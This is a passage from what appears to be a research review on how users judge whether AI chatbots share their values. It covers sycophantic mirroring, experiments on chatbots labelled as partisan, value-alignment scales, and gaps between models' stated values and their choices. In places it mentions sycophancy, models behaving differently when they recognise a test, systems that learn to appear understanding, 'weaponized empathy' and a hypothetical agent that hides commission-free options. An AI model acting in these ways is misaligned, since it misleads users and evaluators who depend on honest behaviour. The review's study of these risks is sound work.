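If she keeps her view to herself, the mirror has to guess and will match her half the time. Five matches then have a likelihood ratio of 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1 in favor of real similarity, which would raise her probability that the similarity is real from 50% to 95%. If she had started at a suspicious 10%, they would raise it to 68%. Four matches and one mismatch favor real similarity by only about 2 to 1. Still, one mismatch is not a strong reason to reject a system, since even the similar one would match her on all five questions only 59% of the time.

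Pretending to hold the opposite view, as some of the Reddit users did, is even more efficient, because she learns about as much from one question as from five asked without revealing her view. But the calculation assumes that the similar system never gives in. Real chatbots give in some of the time, and even Naveed and Fain's objective version sometimes abandoned correct answers under pressure. A system that gave in to her pretended view might still give answers like hers without pressure.

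If the system agreed with her on five questions without being told her views, it probably wouldn't be just repeating them. The matches wouldn't show that it shared her reasons, or that it would act on the values its answers suggest. As with the candidates for guardian, she also needs questions that divide people, or a system that always gives the most popular answer could pass. The questions need to be independent too. If she asks five questions about church schools, and anyone who agrees with her on one agrees on all of them, the five matches count as one, and the ratio is 1.8. The same would be true of political questions if knowing her party were enough to predict all her answers.

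A user may also find it hard to withhold her view. Yazan and colleagues note that commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude store information about their users and tailor replies to it. If a chatbot that only mirrors her could guess her opinion 80% of the time from her job, her wording and last month's conversations, five matching answers would favor real similarity over mirroring by less than 2 to 1.

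## Chatbots presented as taking a side

Users who can't tell whether a chatbot shares their values may hear from other people that it does or doesn't. President Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and Elon Musk's company xAI built its chatbot Grok to be the opposite. Prominent Democrats have objected that AI systems repeat the prejudices in their training data. Such labels place a system on one side regardless of who is using it, whereas a sycophantic chatbot seems to take each user's side.

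In several experiments published in 2026, people could infer a chatbot's side from a label, a list of sources or a consistent stance. The researchers measured different things, including trust in AI, belief in the chatbot's claims and feelings toward political parties. People usually trusted a chatbot less when it took the side they opposed, but it could still change their minds.

### What a warning does to persuasion

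For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that academic economists generally reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one of these claims for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to persuade the person of the economists' view without making up evidence.

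Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing, and another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Half of that group also read about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

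Agreement with the false claim, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no warning. It fell by 0.93 among those who had read about the training data and by 0.86 among those who had also read about Altman, so the strongest warning made the chatbot 28% less persuasive. That warning also cut the share of people who gave up the claim completely from 34% to 22%. The general warning about bias made no difference. People apparently minded bias only when it was against their side, although they may also have learned to ignore general disclaimers.

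People who read the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot than the control group did and argued harder, according to a language model used to compare the transcripts, and they showed little sign of being more dismissive. They rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, but their trust in AI chatbots in general fell by only 0.10 standard deviations.

The researchers used only true statements about Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to President Biden's reelection. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticized the Democratic Party. Both groups then talked to the same chatbot. Someone could probably use true statements to make any AI system look hostile to a party, so such a portrayal is weak evidence of what the system will say about an issue like rent control.

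People also don't seem to have considered which position the bias would favor. Suppose a Republican supports rent control, which is more popular with Democrats. She reads that ChatGPT leans left, and then ChatGPT argues against rent control. Its supposed bias should make the argument more convincing, just as people gave more credit to a scientist whose finding went against his stated values. But DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings weakened persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the position of the person's own party. This evidence is rough, because they classed worry about trade deficits as inconsistent with the Republican position, although Trump campaigned on it.

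### Being moved by a chatbot on the other side

A warning about the chatbot's politics reduced its influence, but most of it remained. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, found even less resistance when chatbots checked the news. They built one chatbot that searched left-leaning news sites and another that searched right-leaning ones, and instructed each to reflect the matching ideology. Both had to cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible.

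The researchers listed the outlets each chatbot used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC or Fox News and Breitbart, without telling participants that the chatbots were liberal or conservative. In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, checked four with each chatbot, and rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot to check all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

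| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Both chatbots assigned | One chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants followed the verdicts of both chatbots, including the wrong ones. A mistaken verdict reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct one raised it. The chatbots were correct about 80% to 91% of the time. Some of the change may reflect what participants thought the researchers expected, since nobody rated the headlines a second time without consulting a chatbot.

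The perceived political distance between participant and chatbot made a reliable difference only for true headlines that favored the side the participant opposed, and only when the researchers assigned the chatbots. Trust in these headlines rose more when the chatbot checking them seemed moderately distant from the participant's politics than when it seemed far away. Chatbots that seemed closest did not raise trust reliably more than those that seemed far away.

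When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Shared politics influenced whom they asked much more than what they believed afterward. One reason may be that a verdict on a headline comes with sources readers can check, so they have less need to judge the adviser. The manipulation was also fairly mild, and many participants saw little difference in how close the two chatbots were to their own politics.

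He and colleagues measured trust in the headlines, not in the chatbot. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* measured both trust in the chatbot and changes of opinion. Its 83 participants, mostly in their twenties, discussed whether economic growth helps the environment with a chatbot that supported their view, opposed it, or gave an argument on each side. They trusted the opposing chatbot least, but 59% of the people who talked to it changed their position, compared with 33% for the supporting chatbot and 31% for the balanced one.

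These figures come from groups of 27 to 29 people, and only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots is statistically significant by the usual test. The researchers counted a move from agreement to "not sure" as a change. A third of participants changed position even after talking to a chatbot that only agreed with them, so many of the opinions were probably loosely held, but the least trusted chatbot was clearly not the least persuasive.

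Participants' comments help explain this. Many of those who talked to the opposing chatbot praised its reasoning, but two complained that it changed sides. The researchers had instructed it to oppose whatever the user said, so when someone came around to its view, it switched to the view that person had just given up. Like a sycophantic chatbot's agreement, its disagreement depended on what the user said, so it was poor evidence that the chatbot held different values.

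The supporting chatbot made participants more agreeable in a later discussion with a person, an effect that trust ratings would not have measured. Each participant discussed the same topic with a research assistant, who at first disagreed. Participants expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges if the chatbot had supported them and in 31% if it had opposed them. People may therefore pick up a way of arguing from a chatbot as well as an opinion.

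In an earlier study, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion about persuasion. They asked 336 Americans how much the United States should spend on defense, on a scale from 1 to 8, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. One chatbot argued for more spending, one argued for less, and one stayed neutral. They concluded that chatbots reliably persuade people whose values they match, and that other people may harden their views in response.

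However, the researchers had told both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism. The chatbot that argued for less spending also suggested moving money to areas such as education and health care, and Wise and colleagues treated it as sharing liberals' values. The experiment therefore didn't cleanly separate the chatbots' values from their conclusions. The table shows how many people moved in the direction a persuasive chatbot argued for, and how many moved the same way after talking to the neutral chatbot.

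| | Wanted more spending after chatbot for more | Wanted more after neutral chatbot | Wanted less spending after chatbot for less | Wanted less after neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 48% | 26% | 23% | 17% |
| Liberals | 37% | 13% | 35% | 13% |

The chatbot that argued for more defense spending won over about 23% more of both liberals and conservatives than the neutral chatbot did, although liberals usually favor defense spending less. The chatbot that argued for less spending did better with liberals. Shared values could explain this, but each of the two groups being compared had only 35 conservatives, so a difference of six percentage points is two people. On average, only the chatbot that argued for more spending differed reliably from the neutral one.

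The claim that views hardened is weaker still. Wise and colleagues report that over half of liberals resisted the chatbot that argued for more spending, but these liberals kept their original rating. Only 11% of liberals lowered their rating after talking to this chatbot, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral one. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 wanted more spending after a chatbot had argued for less, compared with 9 of 35 after a neutral conversation.

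### Party and opinion

In ordinary politics, people infer someone's opinions from their party and vice versa, so it is hard to tell which of the two a listener is responding to. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated them by independently varying whether a chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant.

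The 1,983 participants were American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position, so the opinion the chatbot shared or rejected was probably salient to them. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with the chatbot, which stayed civil. The table compares three of the conditions with the fourth, in which a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed with them. Figures are comparable within a column but not between columns.

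| Chatbot | Satisfaction with the conversation | Willingness to discuss politics with that group | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −0.80 | −0.23 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agrees | −0.28 | −0.63 | −0.45 |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.26 |

Satisfaction depended mostly on the chatbot's opinion. Averaged over both parties, it was about 0.6 points lower on a five-point scale when the chatbot disagreed with the participant, and about 0.1 lower when the chatbot came from the other party. Willingness to talk to the group again depended mostly on party, falling by about 0.6 points when the chatbot came from the other party and 0.2 when it disagreed. Researchers who measured only one of these outcomes could conclude that either party or opinion hardly matters.

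Participants' trust was highest when a chatbot from their own party agreed with them, as the salient value similarity model would predict. But a chatbot from the other party lowered trust more by agreeing with participants than by disagreeing. Trust fell most when a chatbot's opinion clashed with its party. Participants also saw these chatbots as less accurate representatives of their parties, so they may have suspected that the label or the opinion was fake. This fits Kahan and colleagues' warning about staged endorsements of the HPV vaccine, since support from an unexpected source can look like a trick.

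This result needs a planned test. Kim and colleagues did not register the analysis in advance, compared each condition only with the agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party, and asked about AI in general.

The experiment mainly studied hostility between the parties, measured as how much warmer people felt toward their own party than toward the other on a scale from 0 to 100. This gap was about 47 points at the start. Compared with the gap after a chatbot from their own party agreed with them, it was 5.3 points smaller after a chatbot from the other party agreed, mainly because people warmed to that party. It was 3.1 points smaller after a chatbot from their own party disagreed, mainly because people cooled toward their own party.

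A disagreeing chatbot from the other party also reduced the gap, by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when the researchers excluded people who had misread the chatbot's stance. None of the conversations changed people's positions on the issue they had chosen. When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, the differences in warmth were gone. People who had talked with a dissenting chatbot from their own party still saw that party as further from their own view.

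The chatbots changed how people saw the parties, at least briefly, but not people's own opinions. In the fact-checking study, chatbots did change beliefs about headlines. People can change their minds about a headline without giving up anything important to them, but a position they have just written down on abortion or gun policy is probably harder to give up.

### Does similarity add anything to neutrality?

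Like Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels, most experiments on value similarity include no neutral agent, so they can't show whether similarity gains trust or dissimilarity loses it. The experiments with chatbots that took a middle position suggest that dissimilarity lowers trust more than similarity raises it. The balanced chatbot had the highest average trust, and only the opposing one scored clearly lower. In the fact-checking study, moderately distant chatbots had more effect than very distant ones on one kind of headline, but the closest chatbots had no more effect than the moderately distant ones. If this pattern holds, seeming to share a person's values mainly removes a reason for suspicion, so someone who has no such reason won't trust an ally much more than a stranger.

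DiGiuseppe and Robison's results fit this view but can't confirm it, because no participants were told that ChatGPT was on their side. If an own-party label helped as much as an opposing one hurt, agreement with the false claim would have fallen by about 1.54 points instead of 1.20. With about 536 people per group, the difference between the control group and the group with the strongest warning had a standard error of about 0.09, so adding one more group of that size would almost certainly have been enough to detect the extra drop of about 0.34 points. There is reason to doubt that this extra drop would appear, though, because the chatbot was arguing against what people believed, and Kim and colleagues' participants trusted AI less when a chatbot from their own party did that.

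A defender of the salient value similarity model could argue that the neutral chatbot was the one whose values were closer to the participants' own. A student preparing for a discussion may care most about hearing both sides, and a chatbot that presents both shares that value more than one that supports her position. None of these experiments asked people how similar the chatbot's values seemed to their own, so this explanation is possible but untested. It also does little to explain Kim and colleagues' results, in which trust depended on whether the chatbot's party was consistent with its opinion.

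If similarity wins people over, a manipulative chatbot has to find out what each user values and imitate it. But if similarity only removes suspicion, the chatbot just has to avoid looking like an opponent, which is easier. Wise and colleagues told their chatbots to subtly steer users toward a larger defense budget, and one chatbot persuaded both liberals and conservatives without claiming to share their politics.

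### Whether it helps to disclose an AI's values

An obvious remedy is to tell users what values a system has. Gao and colleagues showed people a chart of a writing assistant's supposed values, and reliance fell by an average of 20% across three groups, but only one of those groups differed reliably from the control group.

That group saw the chart before being asked about their own values. The assistant wrote 24% of their text, compared with 36% in the control group, a drop of about a third. The second group answered the survey about their own values before seeing the chart, and the third saw the two sets of answers side by side. The drops in these groups averaged only about 13% and could be due to chance. Even the larger drop is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated the 158 essays as independent, although 79 people wrote two each.

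The chart's effect is clearer by country. Indian participants let the assistant write 51% of their text without a chart and 36% if they saw the chart first. For Americans, the figures were 22% and 11%. People who saw the chart first also wrote essays that were less similar to one another than the control group's and contained more personal detail, such as a family recipe or a holiday tradition. The essays in the other two groups were no less similar to one another than the control group's.

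Gao and colleagues also compared each person's survey answers with the assistant's. Among people who had seen the chart, those whose answers differed more from the assistant's relied on it less, especially when the differences were on social values. The theory of value similarity predicts this, but the researchers left the control group out of the analysis. People whose values are unlike the assistant's may find its suggestions less useful whether or not they have seen a chart, and the control group's answers could have shown whether this was so.

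Disclosing a chatbot's leaning helps if it makes people more careful where the chatbot's values could distort its advice, without discouraging them from using it elsewhere. By that standard, DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings did harm, because they made people resist arguments that most economists would accept. The lists of partisan news outlets in the fact-checking study did little good, since people still followed the chatbots' wrong verdicts. Those mistakes may have had nothing to do with politics, in which case knowing the chatbot's leaning could not have helped people spot them.

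Scientists who disclosed their values did not gain trust, and the same seems likely for AI systems. A more useful disclosure would explain how a system's values might affect the task at hand, as Gao and colleagues suggest. For example, an assistant could tell a woman writing about Diwali that it tends to describe Indian festivals in Western terms, so that she knows what to check. The study by Gao and colleagues also provides a way to test such a disclosure. Each participant wrote one text on a subject where AI suggestions tend to have a Western slant, such as a favorite food or holiday, and another on a subject where the slant is weaker, such as a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. An effective disclosure would reduce reliance on the assistant in the first text and make little difference to the second.

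## Do AI systems act on the values users see in them?

Gao and colleagues showed writers a chart of a language model's stated values. These may differ from the values its choices reflect, and both may differ from the values users see in it. Most of the AI experiments described so far measured only the values users see, often with a few questions that each team had written or adapted itself.

### A scale for perceived alignment

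Lena Hegemann and colleagues describe a common measure, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (October 2026). They collected 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires, reworded them to suit any system, and removed the redundant or irrelevant ones. Seven experts rated the remaining 274, and 106 were kept. About 600 people in the United States and Britain then each saw one of six AI systems and rated it on all 106 items. The systems included a self-driving car, a photo editor and a care robot that enforces its buyer's health goals on an unwilling patient.

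A factor analysis, which looks for items that people answer alike, found two groups. Value understanding is how well a system seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. Its eight items include "can put itself in my shoes". Value manifestation is how well the system's actions and their results seem to reflect what the user wants. Its five items all describe failures, such as "led me away from what I wanted". The two can differ. For example, an email assistant that knows a professor's rules might refuse a student more time after a family emergency, even though the professor would have made an exception.

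The items on understanding are all worded positively, and those on manifestation are all worded negatively. People often respond differently to positive and negative statements whatever the subject, so the wording may partly explain why the items separated into two groups. The manifestation group originally had one positive item, but the researchers dropped it because it fitted poorly in a second sample.

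Among 225 people, overall trust in a system correlated 0.60 with value understanding and 0.64 with value manifestation, slightly higher than in the hostage experiment. But value manifestation correlated most strongly with trust in the system's reliability and competence (0.67), which would count as confidence under the trust-confidence-cooperation model.

Hegemann and colleagues then tested whether systems that behaved well scored higher on the scale than systems that behaved badly. In one pair of videos, a self-driving car either waited for oncoming traffic before turning left or made a risky turn. In a pair of chats, a user wanted a cheap trip to London. One travel agent planned it correctly, while the other planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the better system scored among 658 people.

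| Comparison | Value understanding | Value manifestation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful car and risky car | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Accurate travel agent and mistaken one | 0.45 | 0.96 |

Both parts of the scale detected the difference, manifestation more strongly. But an agent that confuses two cities could still have exactly the user's priorities. The cars come closer to differing in values, since one puts safety before speed, though a viewer might simply think the other drives badly. The scale seems better at detecting that something went wrong than at identifying the cause, so a skillful system with different priorities could score higher than a clumsy one that shares the user's.

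A high score doesn't show that a system acts on the values users see in it, because users can judge only the behavior they see. Suppose an AI travel agent plans a pleasant, cheap trip to London but leaves out every hotel that pays it no commission. The user doesn't know about the missing hotels and so has no reason to rate the agent lower. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise the score may learn to appear understanding, much as training on raters' preferences can produce sycophancy. They recommend pairing the score with measures of behavior that don't depend on the user's impression.

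### A chatbot that describes its user's values

A system might also seem to understand a user because it can describe her values accurately. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people in their twenties to chat with a friendly chatbot called Day for about a month. Day's instructions didn't mention values, and people talked about work, friends and games. A language model then used each person's chats to answer a 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire on that person's behalf. The participants had also answered it themselves.

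The AI's answers were identical to people's own 30% of the time and within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of a match than it may seem, because two sets of random answers would come within a point of each other 44% of the time, and 78% of the time if both used only the three highest points on the scale.

Yun and colleagues also calculated weighted kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement, but only 0.08 for concern about the security of society. For independence of thought it was 0.01, even though 75% of the AI's answers on that value were within a point. Most people probably rate that value highly, so an AI can come close by guessing the same high rating for everyone.

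People's own questionnaire answers are also an imperfect standard, since some participants found they had misread questions. When the 20 participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and 5 preferred the AI's.

The AI needed little information about people to write answers that sounded like them. Participants rated unlabeled answers to the question of what the wealthy owe society, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Answers the AI wrote from a person's chats averaged 4.80, and answers it wrote from only that person's 19 questionnaire scores averaged 4.85. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.55, partly because they were agreeable and vague.

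Participants could then read the AI's reason for each answer it had given on their behalf, and some changed their minds about themselves. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6 in importance, but the AI gave it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. He decided that the AI was right and that he just didn't think about the subject. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment. Other participants resisted, including one who laughed when the AI cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that wealth mattered little to him.

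The study had no group that saw the AI's answers without its reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons added. But its results fit Chan and colleagues' finding that about seven in ten people accepted a randomly assigned description of their values. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 7 agreed that it can have them.

A system could describe a user's values perfectly and still use that knowledge against the user, as a swindler would. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", meaning replies that sound caring but serve to steer people or extract information from them.

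### Stated values and choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states when asked general questions with the decisions it makes in concrete situations.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that seven models stated with the actions they chose. The study covered 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or politics in Germany. The researchers asked each model whether it agreed with a value, such as social power. Separately, they had the model choose between an action that expressed the value, such as deciding for the whole family which doctor to visit, and one that went against it.

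On a score where 1 means that statements and choices always match, GPT-4o-mini did best with 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo worst with 0.18. Yet GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice conflicted in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15%. Both figures can be right because the score they used, called F1, leaves out cases in which the model accepted a value both times. The two figures together imply roughly this breakdown:

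| GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both accepted the value | 5,500 |
| Both rejected the value | 740 |
| One accepted it and the other rejected it | 1,144 |

The model's statements and choices agreed about 83% of the time where it accepted a value at least once, but only about 39% of the time where it rejected a value at least once. Its choices will therefore usually match what it says it accepts, but this tells a user little because it accepts most values. Its statements about which values it rejects would be more informative, but they are unreliable. The match also varied by country. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for settings in the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, so its stated values may mislead some users more than others.

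Choosing between two prepared actions is still far from giving advice in one's own words. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance. A model first marked which of Schwartz's ten values its advice should encourage or discourage, and then wrote the advice. Another model judged which values the advice encouraged. On a sample of 500 situations, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for how well the marked and judged values matched, while random answers would have scored about 0.30.

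Reasoning step by step before replying lowered the score by about 0.04 for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and raised it by 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash. Values such as achievement, power and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. An explanation may therefore include considerations that play no part in the result. Checking and rewriting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning.

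These scores probably exaggerate the gap. The judging model agreed only moderately with human judges (kappa of about 0.62), and its errors would make a perfectly consistent model look inconsistent. A short reply about a job offer may also not mention tradition, even if the model had marked tradition as worth encouraging. The researchers scored such omissions as neutral, which counted as a mismatch.

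People don't always act on their stated values either. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 Americans a Schwartz questionnaire and dilemmas from Reddit, each with four actions that expressed different values. The correlation between how important each of the ten values was in the questionnaire and how often it was chosen over the others in the dilemmas averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values to compare, a single correlation of this size could easily be chance, so the difference between the two averages means little.

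The models also favored the ten values in almost the same proportions as one another in the dilemmas. Every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or more, whereas pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The ten models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, whose maker set out to build an alternative to "woke" AI. Someone who sees one chatbot as an ally and another as an opponent may therefore get advice based on much the same priorities from both, at least on everyday matters. The models could still differ on political questions, and two models can favor a value such as achievement equally often overall but choose it in different dilemmas.

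### How much the gap depends on the questions

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares two models' stated rankings of 16 values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas about risky behavior by AI systems. The correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the values they ranked highly when asked did not tend to rank highly in their choices. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices.

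*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) repeated the test on 24 models and found that the result depends heavily on how researchers ask. The original test made models choose which of two values mattered more, even if they had no clear preference. When the researchers let models answer that it depends or that the two were equal, and then excluded those answers, the remaining statements predicted the models' choices much better. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

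When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation dropped to around zero or below. The remaining choices were too few to produce a reliable ranking, so the high correlation is no more accurate than the low one. The result suggests that anyone who questions a model about its values should give it an easy way to say that it has no clear preference. Putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions often made its choices match that ranking less well.

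### The same dilemma in other words

A system whose choices follow a set of priorities should make the same choice when a dilemma is reworded. The evidence on whether AI systems do this is mixed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five families of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both wordings of a dilemma 90% to 100% of the time. But the test used only ten pairs of wordings, so the true rates could be much lower.

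van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 129,156 judgments by four older models on personal conflicts. In 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict withstood superficial changes in the text but flipped when the point of view changed. Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, which are also the ones where people most want advice. A change of narrator can reasonably affect a verdict if it changes what the reader may infer about the people involved. But it is also what we would expect from a model that sides with whoever is talking.

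A more consistent model is not necessarily less partial. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about moral questions. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas, compared with 6.6% afterward. But when quarrels were told from both sides, the trained model still sided with both narrators 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training. A model that always agrees with the narrator is consistent, but it doesn't share anyone's values. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples reduced how often it sided with both narrators to 26.8%.

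### Which patients models choose

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared models' priorities in allocating kidneys with people's. They gave nine models the same choices between two patients that people had faced in earlier experiments. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may choose differently.

When patients differed only in age or in how much they drank, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less predictable about dependents. People usually favored the patient with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the one with fewer.

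The differences were larger when considerations conflicted. In a comparison with 289 people, most people put a patient's age before drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. People also made exceptions, such as choosing an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In a further set of cases, the models matched people closely when one patient was plainly the stronger candidate, but often went against the majority when people disagreed. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited.

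A doctor could easily overestimate how far a model shares her priorities. She learns almost nothing from its agreement on easy cases, because a model with different priorities would choose the same patients. She learns more from the few contested cases, where different priorities can lead to different choices.

The models' choices also showed little of the disagreement found among people. About 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the models' choices. People often chose a coin flip when it was an option, but the models hardly ever did. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Training raised the share of further decisions that the best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted correctly from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. The trained models also learned to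 flip coins, but over 60% of their flips came in cases where people hadn't hesitated.

Models' choices can also shift with details that should matter little. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among 15 patients from real American transplant records, all medically compatible with the kidney. When the researchers removed blood type, height and weight from the descriptions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a disproportionate number of women, and Gemini 2.0 Pro a disproportionate number of men. With those details included, the proportions were closer to those on the patient list. The study tested fairness between groups, not whose priorities the models followed. But if removing such details can change who gets the kidney, a stated priority such as "the longest wait first" doesn't fully describe how a model chooses.

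In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported that some models behave differently when they recognize a test. A system's choices in dilemmas that are obviously exercises may therefore differ from its choices in real use.

### What each cue can reveal

Users can draw on six kinds of cue to judge whether a system shares their values.

| Cue | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
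|---|---|---|
| Professed values | What the system endorses when asked | Systems endorse most popular values, and their choices only partly follow |
| Agreement with the user | Very little, if the system knows the user's view | A mirror agrees with everyone |
| Explanations | Which considerations the system can connect to a decision | They may name values that don't affect the result, or talk the user into agreeing |
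| Choices in unseen dilemmas | Which value wins when two conflict | They may change with the wording, the narrator or signs of a test |
| Records of action | What the system did when something was at stake | They may omit what the system left undone, and an update can make them out of date |
| Independent evaluation | Behavior in far more cases than a user could check | It may not cover the user's priorities, and the system may recognize it |

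The easiest cues to get are generally the least informative. Any system can say it values honesty, so a user learns little from hearing it, just as a mother learns little when a candidate guardian says he wants her child to be happy. Choices in dilemmas are more informative, provided the user picks questions that divide people and withholds her own view, as in the earlier calculation about mirrors. They are also more stable than statements. Huang and colleagues found that rewording the instructions changed models' questionnaire scores by about 9% on average but their choices in dilemmas by only 2.5%.

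A record of action is harder to fake because the system had to give something up. A useful record for an assistant that manages someone's calendar would show the meetings it declined as well as those it accepted, since its priorities are visible only in what it passed over. Like a phone company's radiation readings, the record is much more convincing if an independent auditor can check it.

Independent evaluators can also run tests that no user has time for, such as presenting 1,000 quarrels from both sides. But an evaluator has to choose which values to test. If it reports that a system is honest and avoids harm, a user who mainly wants her mother's religious wishes put before convenience still doesn't know whether the system will do that. She would need both the evaluator's findings on the system's general conduct and the system's answers to her own questions about the cases she cares about.

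### Whether partial tracking is good enough

A cue can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. People's stated values correlated only about 0.4 with their choices in Huang and colleagues' study, yet it still makes sense to ask a babysitter what she thinks about bedtimes. The same may be true of models. If a model's stated ranking of values correlates 0.7 with the ranking its choices show, as in the best case reported by Mahajan and colleagues, the two rankings will put a random pair of values in the same order about three times in four. At a correlation of 0.2, they will agree about 57% of the time, hardly better than chance.

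A three-in-four chance that a model's stated values match its choices is good enough for choosing a chatbot to help plan a holiday, where the user can see the plan and change it. It is low for a system that acts alone, and the user doesn't know which quarter of the comparisons will be wrong. Consistent errors are less of a problem. If a model always ranks privacy low when asked but always protects it when choosing, someone who has tested its choices can ignore its stated ranking.

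This reply defends professed values, though, and users usually act on an impression of a system's values, which may be even less closely related to its conduct. Suppose perceived similarity correlates 0.6 (an invented figure) with the actual similarity between the system's professed values and the user's. Suppose also that professed similarity correlates 0.3 with similarity in choices, roughly as stated values did with choices in Huang and colleagues' models. If there is no other connection, perceived similarity correlates only 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 with similarity in choices and explains about 3% of its variation. The real correlation could be much higher, because users also see some of what a system does. None of these studies measured it.

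To measure whether AI systems act on the values users see in them, researchers would need the same people's impressions of several systems and a record of those systems' later decisions. Participants could first make about 100 decisions in a field such as scheduling or household spending, which would reveal the priorities that matter in that field better than a general questionnaire did in the hostage experiment. Each participant would then use three assistants for a few weeks. The researchers would set one to follow the participant's priorities, one to follow different priorities, and one to agree with whatever the participant said. The participant would then rate all three on the Perceived Value Alignment Scale and give them a new set of decisions to make without seeing the participant's own answers. These decisions would have to look like ordinary work rather than a test.

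The researchers would have to compare each assistant's rate of agreement with how often the most popular answer would have matched the participant, and with how often participants repeat their own answer when asked again. In Huang and colleagues' study, people who saw the same four-option dilemma twice in one session gave the same answer only 69% of the time, so an assistant that matched someone on 69% of such questions would agree with them about as often as they agreed with themselves.

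The study would also need many participants. If one assistant agrees with a person on 60 of 100 decisions and another on 50, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Averaging the difference over 100 people would bring the standard error below one point. Companies whose assistants already act for users could run a rougher version now by checking whether people who rate an assistant as sharing their values undo its actions less often.

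The most informative result would be how similar to themselves participants rate the agreeing assistant. It would have no priorities of its own to apply to the new decisions, so it would probably match participants' choices less often than the assistant built on their priorities. If participants rated the two equally similar to themselves after weeks of use, their impressions would not have reflected a difference that affects the decisions they hand over.
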